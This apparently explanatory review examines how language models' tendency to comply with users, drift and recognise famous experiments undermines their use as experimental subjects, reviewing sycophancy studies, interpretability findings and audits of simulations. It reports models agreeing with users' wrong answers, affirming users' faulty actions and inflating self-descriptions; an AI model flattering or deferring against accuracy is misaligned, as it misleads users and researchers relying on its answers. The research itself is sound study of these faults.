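# How language models' compliance with users affects their reliability as experimental subjects

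## What does an experiment need from its subjects, and how are language models used as subjects?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned the statistical patterns of a very large body of text and uses them to reply to what a person types. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on one. Since then, economists, psychologists and political scientists have begun to use language models in place of human volunteers. The model receives the instructions of an experiment and produces choices or answers, which the researcher analyses. A language model used this way is called an LLM subject. LLM subjects are cheap, and a researcher can run one a thousand times in an afternoon.

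Language models can be unreliable experimental subjects because they tend to give users what they ask for or seem to want (the compliance tendency), and because their behaviour shifts over long conversations (drift). How much either tendency harms an experiment depends on what the experiment needs from its subjects and on how the model produces its answers.

### How a model produces a reply

An LLM writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time, using a procedure that Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) describe in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. The model computes a probability for each possible next word given the text so far. The program then draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text so far is "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was", "grammatical" might have a probability of 0.7 and "ungrammatical" 0.3. Because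 the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program picks the most likely word nearly every time.

A language model computes its next word from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including the conversation so far. A developer or researcher usually starts the context with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model. The system prompt may assign a persona, a character, trait or background for the model to adopt, with a line as simple as "I want you to act as a mathematician".

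Training sets a model's internal numbers, and conversations do not change them. The model seems to remember earlier messages in a conversation because the software resends them with each new one. A new session does not include that text, so the model starts from the same state as before. Some chat products store notes about a user and add them to later conversations, but researchers can leave these out by sending prompts straight to the model. Experimenters can therefore erase a model's memory whenever they want, which psychologists cannot do with human volunteers.

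### Three uses of a model as subject

Aher and colleagues used language models to simulate human participants. In their version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, a text describes an experimenter telling "Ms. Wagner" to punish a learner's mistakes with shocks, using a panel of 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The model then writes what she does next. The researchers created more participants by changing the title (Mr, Ms, Mx) and surname. Recent models reproduced the known human findings in three of four experiments. In the fourth, on the wisdom of crowds, most participants simulated by the newest models gave perfectly correct answers to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium, unlike real crowds. This failure matters because simulated participants are useful only to the extent that they behave as people would.

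Other researchers study the model itself. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had four models divide 100 points between two accounts, over 25 rounds with changing exchange rates, and scored the consistency of their choices from 0 to 1. On the tasks about risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000, and two much smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, scored 0.980 and 0.953. Averages in comparable human experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. These human figures are included for comparison, and the finding about the models does not depend on them.

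A user simulator is a language model that plays the human user in a test of another AI system. For example, a shop can test its customer-service assistant by having a second model play a customer who demands a refund for a late parcel. The test is meant to evaluate only the assistant, but if the simulated customer gives up after one polite refusal, the assistant will score better than it would with real customers.

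### What a controlled experiment needs

In a controlled experiment, the researcher randomly assigns subjects to groups and treats the groups differently. Randomisation lets the researcher attribute a difference between the groups' answers to the difference in treatment, plus some noise, as the research network EGAP explains in *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. This inference holds under four conditions.

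The treatments in an experiment must differ in only one respect. If subjects each read one of two letters, and one letter is both sadder and longer, researchers can't tell which difference affected the responses. Subjects must respond to the situation itself, not to what they think the researcher's hypothesis is. Observations must be independent, so that one subject's answer doesn't influence another's. Subjects must also stay the same unless treated, or researchers will mistake a change that would have happened anyway for an effect of the treatment.

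Answers from separate sessions with a language model are independent in the sense that the sessions share no text, so one answer can't influence the next. But all sessions with one model sample from the same set of probabilities, so running a thousand of them is closer to questioning one person who forgets each session than to questioning a thousand people. More sessions give a more precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but add little about how a varied population would answer it. When a researcher puts many tasks into one context, the answers are no longer independent even in this limited sense. Wang and colleagues found that presenting all 25 rounds in a single prompt made the Llama and Qwen models less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 remained stable.

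An experiment needs its subject to stay the same, but a model that gradually drifts from its assigned persona is a different subject by the end of the session. An experiment also needs subjects not to act on the hypothesis, and a model's compliance threatens this requirement. Psychologists have studied this problem in people for six decades.

### Demand characteristics

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described how much people will do for an experimenter. Acquaintances whom he and his associates asked to do five push-ups as a favour usually responded "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment usually asked "Where?" Other subjects were given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took their watches and said he would return eventually, but he gave up after five and a half hours,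 before they did. Even subjects who had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces kept going for hours. These were informal pilots with three or four people per group, so they illustrate subjects' compliance but don't measure it.

Orne's explanation was that volunteers want the study to succeed and try to be a "good subject". They look for what the researcher hopes to find and, largely without meaning to, supply it. Cues to the hypothesis can come from campus rumour, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne called these cues demand characteristics. For example, a subject who takes the same test before and after a treatment can see that the researcher expects a change. On this account, behaviour in an experiment depends on both the treatment and the demand characteristics as the subject perceives them. The demand effect is the change in a result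 that comes from subjects acting on these cues. Its direction is uncertain. Orne suspected that cues work best when they are not obvious, because a subject who sees plainly what the researcher wants may overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

The psychologists Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, divide the process into knowledge, motivation and strategy. A participant may guess the hypothesis correctly, guess it wrongly, or not form a guess. Those who form a guess may want to comply with it or work against it, so a participant who guesses the opposite of the true hypothesis and works against that guess ends up supporting the true one. Participants' strategies for producing the response also differ. Some fake it, some deliberately imagine the effect and so really feel it, and others bring about a real experience without noticing that they have done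 so, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. In an older study they cite, subjects had to say whether samples of water contained salt. All the samples were distilled water, but about 30% of the subjects later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

The concepts of knowledge and motivation apply fairly well to LLM subjects, at least as patterns in behaviour, because a researcher can check whether a model names the hypothesis when asked and whether its answers change when the hypothesis does. The strategies depend on inner experience, and a transcript is not enough to establish that. Transcripts of people also have limits. Corneille and Lush report an experiment by Nichols and Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted knowing it when interviewed afterwards.

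### Why the raw difference hides the demand effect

A hypothetical charity wants to know whether a fundraising letter works better with the story of one child in it. A researcher runs 1,000 sessions with the plain letter and 1,000 with the story, each with a simulated participant who decides whether to give. In the plain group 30% donate, and in the story group 50% do, a rise of 20 points. Suppose the story itself accounts for 8 of those points, and the other 12 come from subjects who donate because they guess that the story is supposed to work.

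The researcher sees only the sum of the story's effect and the demand effect. A total of 20 points could be 8 from the story and 12 from demand, all from one or the other, or even 25 from the story minus 5 from subjects resisting the hypothesis. Ten thousand more sessions would reduce the noise around the 20 but wouldn't reveal the split. Random assignment doesn't help either, because the story delivers the cue, so every subject who gets the story also gets the cue. Corneille and Lush make the general point that when expectations differ between the groups, the treatment and the expectation become confounded. The demand effect then breaks the rule that treatments differ in only one respect.

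To get further, the researcher has to vary the expectation separately from the letter. The political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this with people. They disclosed the hypothesis to a random part of their respondents and computed a difference in differences:

(treated − control, among those who learned the hypothesis) − (treated − control, among those who did not)

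If people help to confirm what they know the researcher expects, the treatment effect should be larger among the informed, and the result positive. Applied to the invented letter experiment, with a further group that reads the opposite expectation, the method might give these figures:

| What subjects read beforehand | Donate, plain letter | Donate, letter with story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
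| Nothing about the hypothesis | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| The researcher expects the story to raise donations | 30% | 52% | 22 points |
| The researcher expects the story to lower donations | 30% | 24% | −6 points |

Disclosing the true hypothesis adds only 2 points because most subjects had already guessed it, but a researcher who stopped there would conclude that demand hardly matters. Stating the opposite expectation shifts the result by 26 points, which shows that it does. Even then, the researcher can only place the true effect between −6 and 22, and can't separate it exactly from the effect of demand. The range includes the true value of 8, provided that a stated expectation influences subjects at least as much as an unaided guess. It also includes zero, so the researcher can't rule out that there is no effect. The more compliant the subjects are, the wider and less informative the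 range is.

### How large demand effects are in people

Mummolo and Peterson ran five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, repeating five well-known political science experiments on topics such as welfare, partisan news and support for war against democracies. Some respondents got a hint of the hypothesis, some got an explicit statement of it, and some got a statement that predicted an effect in one direction or the other. None of this information made people more likely to confirm what the researchers said they expected. An offer of $0.25 for answers that fitted the hypothesis had some effect on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where it raised the treatment effect in the war experiment by 14 points, but it had no effect in samples from the survey firm Qualtrics.

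They also looked at people who work out the hypothesis unaided, the blind spot in the letter example. Respondents who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed no reliably larger effect in the next. The estimated difference is uncertain, but if it were accurate and entirely due to demand, an effect of 18 points would have appeared as about 21.

Later work with online samples supports this. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 participants: a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma, and an intervention on attitudes towards a group. Disclosing the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. Economists have found small effects even with stronger manipulations. De Quidt, Haushofer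 and Roth, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), deliberately induced demand in 11 classic tasks and obtained bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could distort results by steering a study's two groups in opposite directions. This did not reverse or eliminate any directional effect, though in large online samples it could make a small effect appear where there was none.

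*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies and finds that demand effects in people are small on average, at 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. But the average is a poor guide to any single experiment, because the effect in a further study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.46, a moderate push against the hypothesis, to 0.89, a large one in its favour. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) are more reassuring and argue that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

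How far these findings apply to language models depends on why people are so hard to sway. Mummolo and Peterson point to inattention, because many respondents could not pick the hypothesis out of a list minutes after reading it. A blog post on their study, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays a researcher named Sood's stronger claim that inattention is the whole explanation. People may also not care what the researcher wants. Neither inattention nor indifference looks like a dependable protection when the subject is an LLM. The model computes its reply from the entire context, including any stray sentence about the hypothesis, and developers train it to do what users ask. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the human findings hold for models, and have to measure the effect in the models themselves.

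### Four behaviours that look alike in a transcript

That measurement is easy to misread because an answer that looks compliant can have several causes. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to play a retired teacher who gives to charity and to keep its answers short. The researcher says that the child's story surely makes the teacher more likely to donate, and the model replies, "Yes, it does."

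The reply may be sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or deferring to a user at the expense of accuracy or of the model's own earlier answer. It may also be acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes whatever the content, or role-play, since a charitable retired teacher could well be moved by the story. The reply's brevity, at least, is instruction following.

The researcher can tell these causes apart by running the experiment again with one thing changed. If she voices the opposite opinion and the answer changes to match, the model is deferring to the user. To test for acquiescence, she leaves out her opinion and asks in one session whether the story makes the teacher more likely to give, and in another whether it makes the teacher less likely to give. If the model says yes both times, it is acquiescing, because the answers contradict each other and there was no opinion to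 defer to. If the answer changes when the persona is a miser instead of a teacher and the researcher's words stay the same, the answer came from the persona. Deleting an instruction shows what that instruction contributed.

Sycophancy and acquiescence are faults in almost any experiment, unless the researcher set out to study them. Researchers deliberately ask for role-play and instruction following, which do harm only when the persona or the instruction gives away the desired result. A persona can also affect some behaviors more than others. When Wang and colleagues assigned their models different personas, including occupations, the personas shifted preferences in games about sharing, cooperation and risk but made no significant difference to how consistent the budget choices were.

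## Why do language models go along with users, and how strong is the tendency?

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with a list of similar questions, because such lists occur in its training text. Developers therefore train it further, partly on people's judgements about which replies are better. Researchers have long blamed this step for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users. The evidence supports them, but later experiments have also produced sycophancy without this step.

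### How training can reward agreement

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot writes two replies to the same message, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a rater would like a reply. They then gradually adjust the chatbot's internal numbers so that its replies score higher with the reward model. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), leaves out the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

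The score measures raters' approval, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a reply is true. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a paragraph about it. One reply corrects the mistake, and the other provides the paragraph without correcting it. A rater who shares the belief, or finds the correction pedantic, prefers the second reply. If raters do this in 55 of 100 such pairs, the reward model will score agreement slightly above correction. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores higher, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

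Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this bias in the preference data itself in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that human preference data contains biases that teach models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

Newer experiments show that people do prefer the agreeable reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model set up either to take their side or not to. Those who talked to the agreeing model were surer afterward that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. In both experiments, participants rated the agreeing model's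 replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The participants were users rather than paid raters, but developers who train on users' feedback would be training on preferences like these.

A few developers publish a saved copy of their model after each stage of training, which lets outsiders see when the tendency to agree with users grows. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked such copies about everyday choices, for example whether Luna is the better name for a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question increased how often the open model OLMo 3.1 32B agreed, by 19 points before its preference training stage (DPO) and by 42 points after it. The later stages of training raised agreement with a stated preference in all four model families that Parikh checked.

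### What training for warmth adds

A model can become more sycophantic without any preference data, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone, instructing it to keep the content the same. They then trained five 2024 models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies, and compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

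To separate sycophancy from plain error, researchers asked each question with and without a user's wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Subtracting one error rate from the other cancels out the questions that a model gets wrong both times, so the difference comes from questions where the user's belief changed the answer.

On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12 when the message also expressed an emotion. This suggests that extra deference to the user accounts for only 4 or 5 of those 11 or 12 points. The rest, about 7 points, was a general loss of accuracy that appeared even when the user had expressed no view.

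Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the training procedure itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also kept their general ability, since all but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns warmth from human text may also learn to avoid contradicting users. They did not test this explanation directly.

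Using the system prompt to instruct models to be warm, without retraining them, produced similar but smaller losses, which varied more between models. A researcher who asks for a friendly, caring participant may therefore also get a more deferential one.

### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer revises a long list of numbers for every word, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word of the reply. In open models, researchers can read these numbers, change them, and see how the answer is affected.

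Wang and colleagues used both techniques to study the effect of a user's opinion. They gave seven small models four-option exam questions, either plain or with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Random guessing would have selected it 25% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, at most 4.4% for any model.

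Stating a belief in the first person ("I am a professor and I believe") produced 13.6% more agreement on average than stating it in the third person ("a professor believes"). If larger models behave the same way, a researcher who writes "I expect the story to raise donations" biases a simulated donor more than a researcher who writes that some researchers expect it to.

To find where a user's opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues checked which answer Llama 3.1 8B would have given if processing had stopped at each layer. Without an opinion in the prompt, a preference for the correct answer emerged in the later half of the model's 32 layers. With an opinion, that preference never became strong, and from about layer 19 the model favoured the user's answer. The late layers help to cause this behaviour. When the researchers copied the internal numbers at a single late layer from a run without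 an opinion into a run with one, agreement with the wrong opinion fell by 36%. Copying in the other direction produced sycophancy where the user had expressed no opinion.

The opinion enters the computation earlier than this, but reading off the answer at each layer cannot detect information that the model has not yet turned into an answer. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a third version of each question, with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. The model's reply changes to B both in this version and in the version with the opinion, but B is wrong only in the version with the opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the information behind the swapped letters began to matter at layer 17, where the model settles on an answer, while the information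 behind the opinion began to matter around layer 12. The opinion is therefore already present when the model retrieves its answer, and it biases the retrieval.

Chen and colleagues traced the user's opinion to a small set of attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, from the Mistral and Gemma families, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most important heads were the same when the question had no lettered options. Eight were also the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for instance calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

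When the user questioned an answer without proposing another ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the top ten heads were the same as when the user suggested an answer. Several of the others held the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A change of answer after "Are you sure?" therefore has partly different causes from a change after "I believe it's B", even though the two look alike in a transcript.

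Flattery is also separate from agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a user who is wrong, agreement with a user who is right, and exaggerated praise. For each behaviour, they computed the average difference between the model's internal numbers when the behaviour was present and when it was absent. Adding that difference during a reply makes the behaviour more likely. In Qwen3-30B, adding the difference for agreement with wrong claims changed the rate of that behaviour by about 17 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the rates of the other two by about 1 point at most. Training that removes flattery may therefore not reduce agreement with false claims, and a crude attempt to remove agreement could also stop a model from agreeing when the user is right.

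These findings come from small and medium-sized open models. Chen and colleagues worked only with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and kept only questions where an opinion was known to change a correct answer. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the large commercial models that many experimenters use, so the only evidence for those models is their behaviour.

### How often models side with users

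The best-known measurement is by Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. In the October 2025 version of their paper, the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. *Science* published the study in 2026, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites the result as 49–51%. The difference appears to be in percentage points, because human answers to general requests for advice endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models' rate was about 47 points higher.

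The models' rate covers only replies that took an explicit position on the user's action, which for the typical model was 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. Cheng and colleagues report that the result also holds when they count implicit approval. The human answers came from highly rated Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people.

A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. Flipping a coin would also clear about half. Because the sample included no posters judged to be in the right, the test can't show whether the models side with users or are just bad at judging conflicts.

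Telling the same conflict from both sides solves this problem, because a model that clears whichever party is asking contradicts itself. In Klem and Peters's 2026 tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accessed through the developer's API, did this in 82.3% of 1,000 pairs of accounts. A habit of answering "not at fault" no matter who asks could also produce this result, so the paired test does not prove that the model is responding to the user.

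Parikh has the broadest recent data, on 106 models, collected between July and early October 2026. He asked about both options in each of 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take, so a model's own preference cancels out. The models had to reply with only "Yes" or "No". The table shows how often some of the models said yes to the user's option under three wordings. The last two columns are sums of the rounded differences that Parikh reports, so they may be off by a point.

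| Model | "Is Luna the better choice?" | "Luna is the better choice, right?" | "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 50% | 79% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35% | 32% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 30% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 18% | 64% |
| Average of all 106 | 48% | 41% | 68% |

When a user seeks confirmation by adding "right?", many newer models agree less often, though some older models agree more often. The effect was clearly negative in 35 models and clearly positive in 8, and within model families it became more negative with later releases. Sycophancy therefore does not seem to be a simple pull towards what the user wants, since that should make "right?" raise agreement.

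These models still defer to users, though. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral version, GPT-5.6 Luna (the shared name is a coincidence) agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had already decided, though both messages reveal the same preference. Parikh concludes that the newer models respond to the form of the request, and he suspects that developers may have trained them against agreeing with requests roughly like the "right?" version. Citing the GPT-5 system card, he notes that OpenAI added a training signal against sycophancy after it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

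A model can reasonably agree that either name might be better, which accounts for some of the gap between "maybe?" and "right?". Parikh also tried "Should I go with Luna?" and its two variants, where that reading is less natural. The gap shrank from 27 to 21 points but remained positive in 103 models. The choices have no correct answer, and a model that answers "No" may be refusing to choose, so the study measures deference on matters of taste and judgement rather than factual error.

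A model can show little sycophancy on a standard test and still give an experimenter biased answers when the prompt is slightly different. These figures also all come from single messages, and sycophancy often increases in longer conversations.

### Does the tendency carry over to questionnaires?

Most questionnaires state no opinion for a model to defer to, but their format can still distort answers. In people, the classic distortion is acquiescence, a bias towards "yes" of roughly 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for it with more than 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish, all based on legal texts. A neutral version of a question asked whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

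Braun found the opposite of the human pattern. In English, the models leaned towards "no", and he concludes they did so whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

The English results rule out a human-like pull towards "yes" in these models. GPT-4o rejected the proposed description in 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions and in 2,145 of the plain yes/no versions. It is less certain that the models lean towards the word "no" itself, because that claim rests on the version that asked whether they disagreed with the description, where "no" meant accepting it. GPT-4o had accepted the description 2,129 times in the neutral version, so it should have said "no" 2,129 times here, but it did so only 1,476 times. Braun sees an increase because he compares the 1,476 with the 1,265 neutral rejections, but the other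 four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. His counts fit better with a lean towards rejecting the statement, which the models did more often in every yes/no version than in the neutral one. The neutral version always listed the accepting option first, so a preference for the first option may explain part of the gap.

Other models do tend to say "yes". When Parikh replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters A and B, much of the older models' agreement with "right?" disappeared. The effect fell from 24 points to 6 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 16 to 0 in Qwen 2.5 72B. The newer models' resistance almost always remained. Survey designers can't assume that a model's bias runs in the same direction as people's, or even as another model's, so they have to test each model they use with opposite versions of the question.

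Personality surveys are also subject to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave language models a standard personality test and varied how many questions the models saw at once. With more questions in view, the models described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and outgoing and as less anxious. GPT-4's scores moved by about 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, a very large shift. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the effect without removing it, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't be the whole cause. The answers moved towards what people in general approve of, although no user had expressed a wish, so a test for deference to a stated opinion would not have caught the shift.

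### What counts as sycophancy, and where to measure it

Researchers disagree about what to measure. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five methods in use. Some researchers give the user a background and check whether the model's answers shift to suit it. Others ask "Are you sure?", plant misleading words in the question, or pair an image with a false description. The fifth method uses a second language model, for example to label replies as sycophantic.

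Each method can pick up something other than sycophancy. A model that adapts its answer to a user's background may be personalising it sensibly, and one that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may have been unsure to begin with. Klem and Peters also point to two benchmarks that rank the same models in reverse order. Gemini is the most sycophantic in one, which mainly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic in the other, which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. Agreement and praise have separate internal causes, so both rankings could be correct.

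Batzner and colleagues also object that sycophancy depends on how people perceive a reply, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured this. They recommend a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", for automated tests. Human perception matters more for chatbots' effects on their users than for experiments with LLM subjects, where the problem is that the answer changes with the user's opinion, whether or not anyone would call the reply fawning.

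The choice of baseline can change a sycophancy score even when the definition stays the same, so a score is hard to interpret without its baseline question. Parikh measured the effect of "right?" on Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement against three neutral questions. Agreement dropped by 19 points compared with "Is Luna the better choice?" and by 51 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" It dropped by only 2 points compared with a question that named both options, because the model almost never said yes to that question and its agreement could hardly go lower.

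A chat website or app can also give different answers from the application programming interface (API), which lets a program query the model directly, even under the same model name. This is because the chat product may add its own system prompt, safety filters and stored notes about the user, or pass the message to a different version of the model. Most members of the public use the chat product, while researchers usually use the API. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on the API.

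In 2026, Klem and Peters compared replies through the API with replies in the chat product for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using the same prompts and collecting 57,000 replies in all. The chat products were generally more sycophantic. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, which would turn a rate of 20% through the API into about 65% in the chat product. On the paired conflicts, however, DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the chat product, where it cleared both sides in 43% of cases, compared with 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters also describe an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which found more overt praise from GPT-4o through the API than in ChatGPT, and practically no difference for GPT-5. The direction of the difference varies by model and by measure, so researchers can't use a standard correction to convert API results to chat results or the reverse.

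If one team runs an experiment through the API and another repeats it in the chat product, the second team is testing a different subject, possibly one with a system prompt the team can't see. A failed replication is then only weak evidence against the original finding. The API is better for most experiments, but its results may not match what the public encounters. Researchers studying the public's experience have to use the chat product, which the company may change without notice.

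Results vary somewhat even when a test is repeated through the same route. When Parikh repeated part of his study through the API on 91 models, their ranking barely changed, but for 22 of them the effect changed from statistically significant to non-significant or the reverse. Researchers need to report the exact model version, route, settings and dates so that others can check their work, and to judge replications by effect size, because significance can change between runs of the same test.

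## Do models recognise the experiment and produce the result it is known for?

A model can pick up what a researcher expects even when nobody states an opinion. Textbooks, lecture notes and papers describe famous experiments, usually with their results, and language models learn from this text. A model may therefore recognise almost every well-known experiment, much as a psychology student who volunteers for a study may recognise it from a lecture.

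This knowledge distorts a result only if the model connects the instructions with the experiment and answers differently because of it. Current models can usually make the connection when asked. It is harder to show that the connection changes their answers, and whether it does seems to depend on the model and the experiment.

### How often models can name the experiment

The largest test is part of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of published simulations in which several language models interact as a small society, for example to see whether a rumour spreads or a group polarises. The researchers searched four databases and found 576 such studies in 350 papers, dated from December 2022 to May 2026. They judged each study against six requirements, which PIMMUR abbreviates. The simulated people, or agents, should have varied profiles, interact with one another, keep memories, act under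 minimal control from the prompt and be unaware of the hypothesis. The sixth requirement, realism, is that researchers compare the results with data on real people. Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six.

To test whether models were unaware of what was being studied, the team showed six 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the instructions from each study. They then told each model to forget those instructions, work out what the user had intended and name the social phenomenon under study. Three language models judged 65.2% of the answers correct, excluding studies whose prompts the team could not obtain.

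The identification rate varied widely by topic. The models identified about 95% of the studies that used ultimatum or dictator games, in which players divide a sum of money, and 91% of those about contributing to a public good. They identified only 8% of the few simulations of crowd movement.

Some prompts make the experiment easy to identify. Anyone who has taken an economics course could recognise the ultimatum game from instructions that let one player propose a split and the other reject it. The question also told the model that the user was studying a social phenomenon. The 65.2% therefore measures how often a model can identify an experiment after being told that there is one. It doesn't show that the model would have noticed unprompted while taking part, or that noticing would have changed what it did.

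The team also believes that the problem grows as models improve, because the recognition rate was only 50.8% in an earlier pilot with models such as GPT-4o. But the pilot used 39 papers from a different search, limited to those that compared their simulations with human social behaviour. The rise of 14 points could come from the newer models, the different papers or both. Running the older models on the new prompts would show which.

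### What happened when researchers hid the design

The PIMMUR team repeated five published simulations under its own rules. In two of them, on social balance and herd behaviour, the effect was weaker when the team made the design harder to recognise.

Social balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946, predicts that groups of three settle into certain patterns, such as three friends or two friends with a common enemy. A later version also accepts three mutual enemies. In the original simulation, by Cisneros-Velarde, each agent reads its relationships as plain facts ("you like J, J dislikes K, you like K") and then chooses whether its new opinion of J will be positive or negative. The team ran this with the 2024 model Llama 3 70B, starting ten times from each of the 64 possible patterns of likes and dislikes. The share of balanced groups was 60.7%.

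In the team's redesign, the agents had names and personalities and learned about one another only by chatting. They described their feelings in free text, and a program scored the descriptions as positive or negative. The share of balanced groups fell to 34.4%. The team concludes that the models have no tendency toward balance of their own and reproduce the pattern the theory predicts when the prompt supplies a template for it.

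As evidence, the team reports that agents in the original version often cited Heider's theory when they explained their choices. This is the closest the audit comes to showing unprompted recognition, but the team gives no count. The original prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, so the mention of Heider may be a justification that played no part in the choice.

The team also introduced its changes step by step. Changing how the agents interacted made almost no difference. The team credits the varied profiles with a drop of 14 points and unawareness with a drop of 26. Separate effects of that size would add up to 40 points, but the whole redesign lowered the share by only 26.3. The 26 is therefore probably the total drop after all the changes, which leaves about 12 points for the unawareness step.

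Even those 12 points can't all be an effect of awareness, because the same step also removed the facts about who liked whom. An agent that doesn't know J and K are enemies has no reason to take sides between them, whether or not its training data included Heider.

Balance also did not vanish, although the team claims it did. If balance requires both members of each pair to feel the same way about each other, only 5 of the 64 starting patterns (about 8%) are balanced. The final share was 34.4%, which is well above that. Some of the rise may simply reflect friendliness, since the agents in the redesign tended to keep all their friends, and three mutual friends count as balanced.

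In the herd experiment, originally by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini answers a multiple-choice question and then sees a list of other agents' answers. The experiment measures how often the model switches to the answer the others favour. In the redesign, the model instead talked with agents instructed to favour that answer, and had to work out their views from the conversation. Across 2,152 questions, the model switched more often when it saw the list, with an odds ratio of 1.54, which would raise a switching rate of 30% to about 40%. However, the list is also clearer evidence of what the group thinks than a conversation is, so the model could have switched more often without recognising the experiment.

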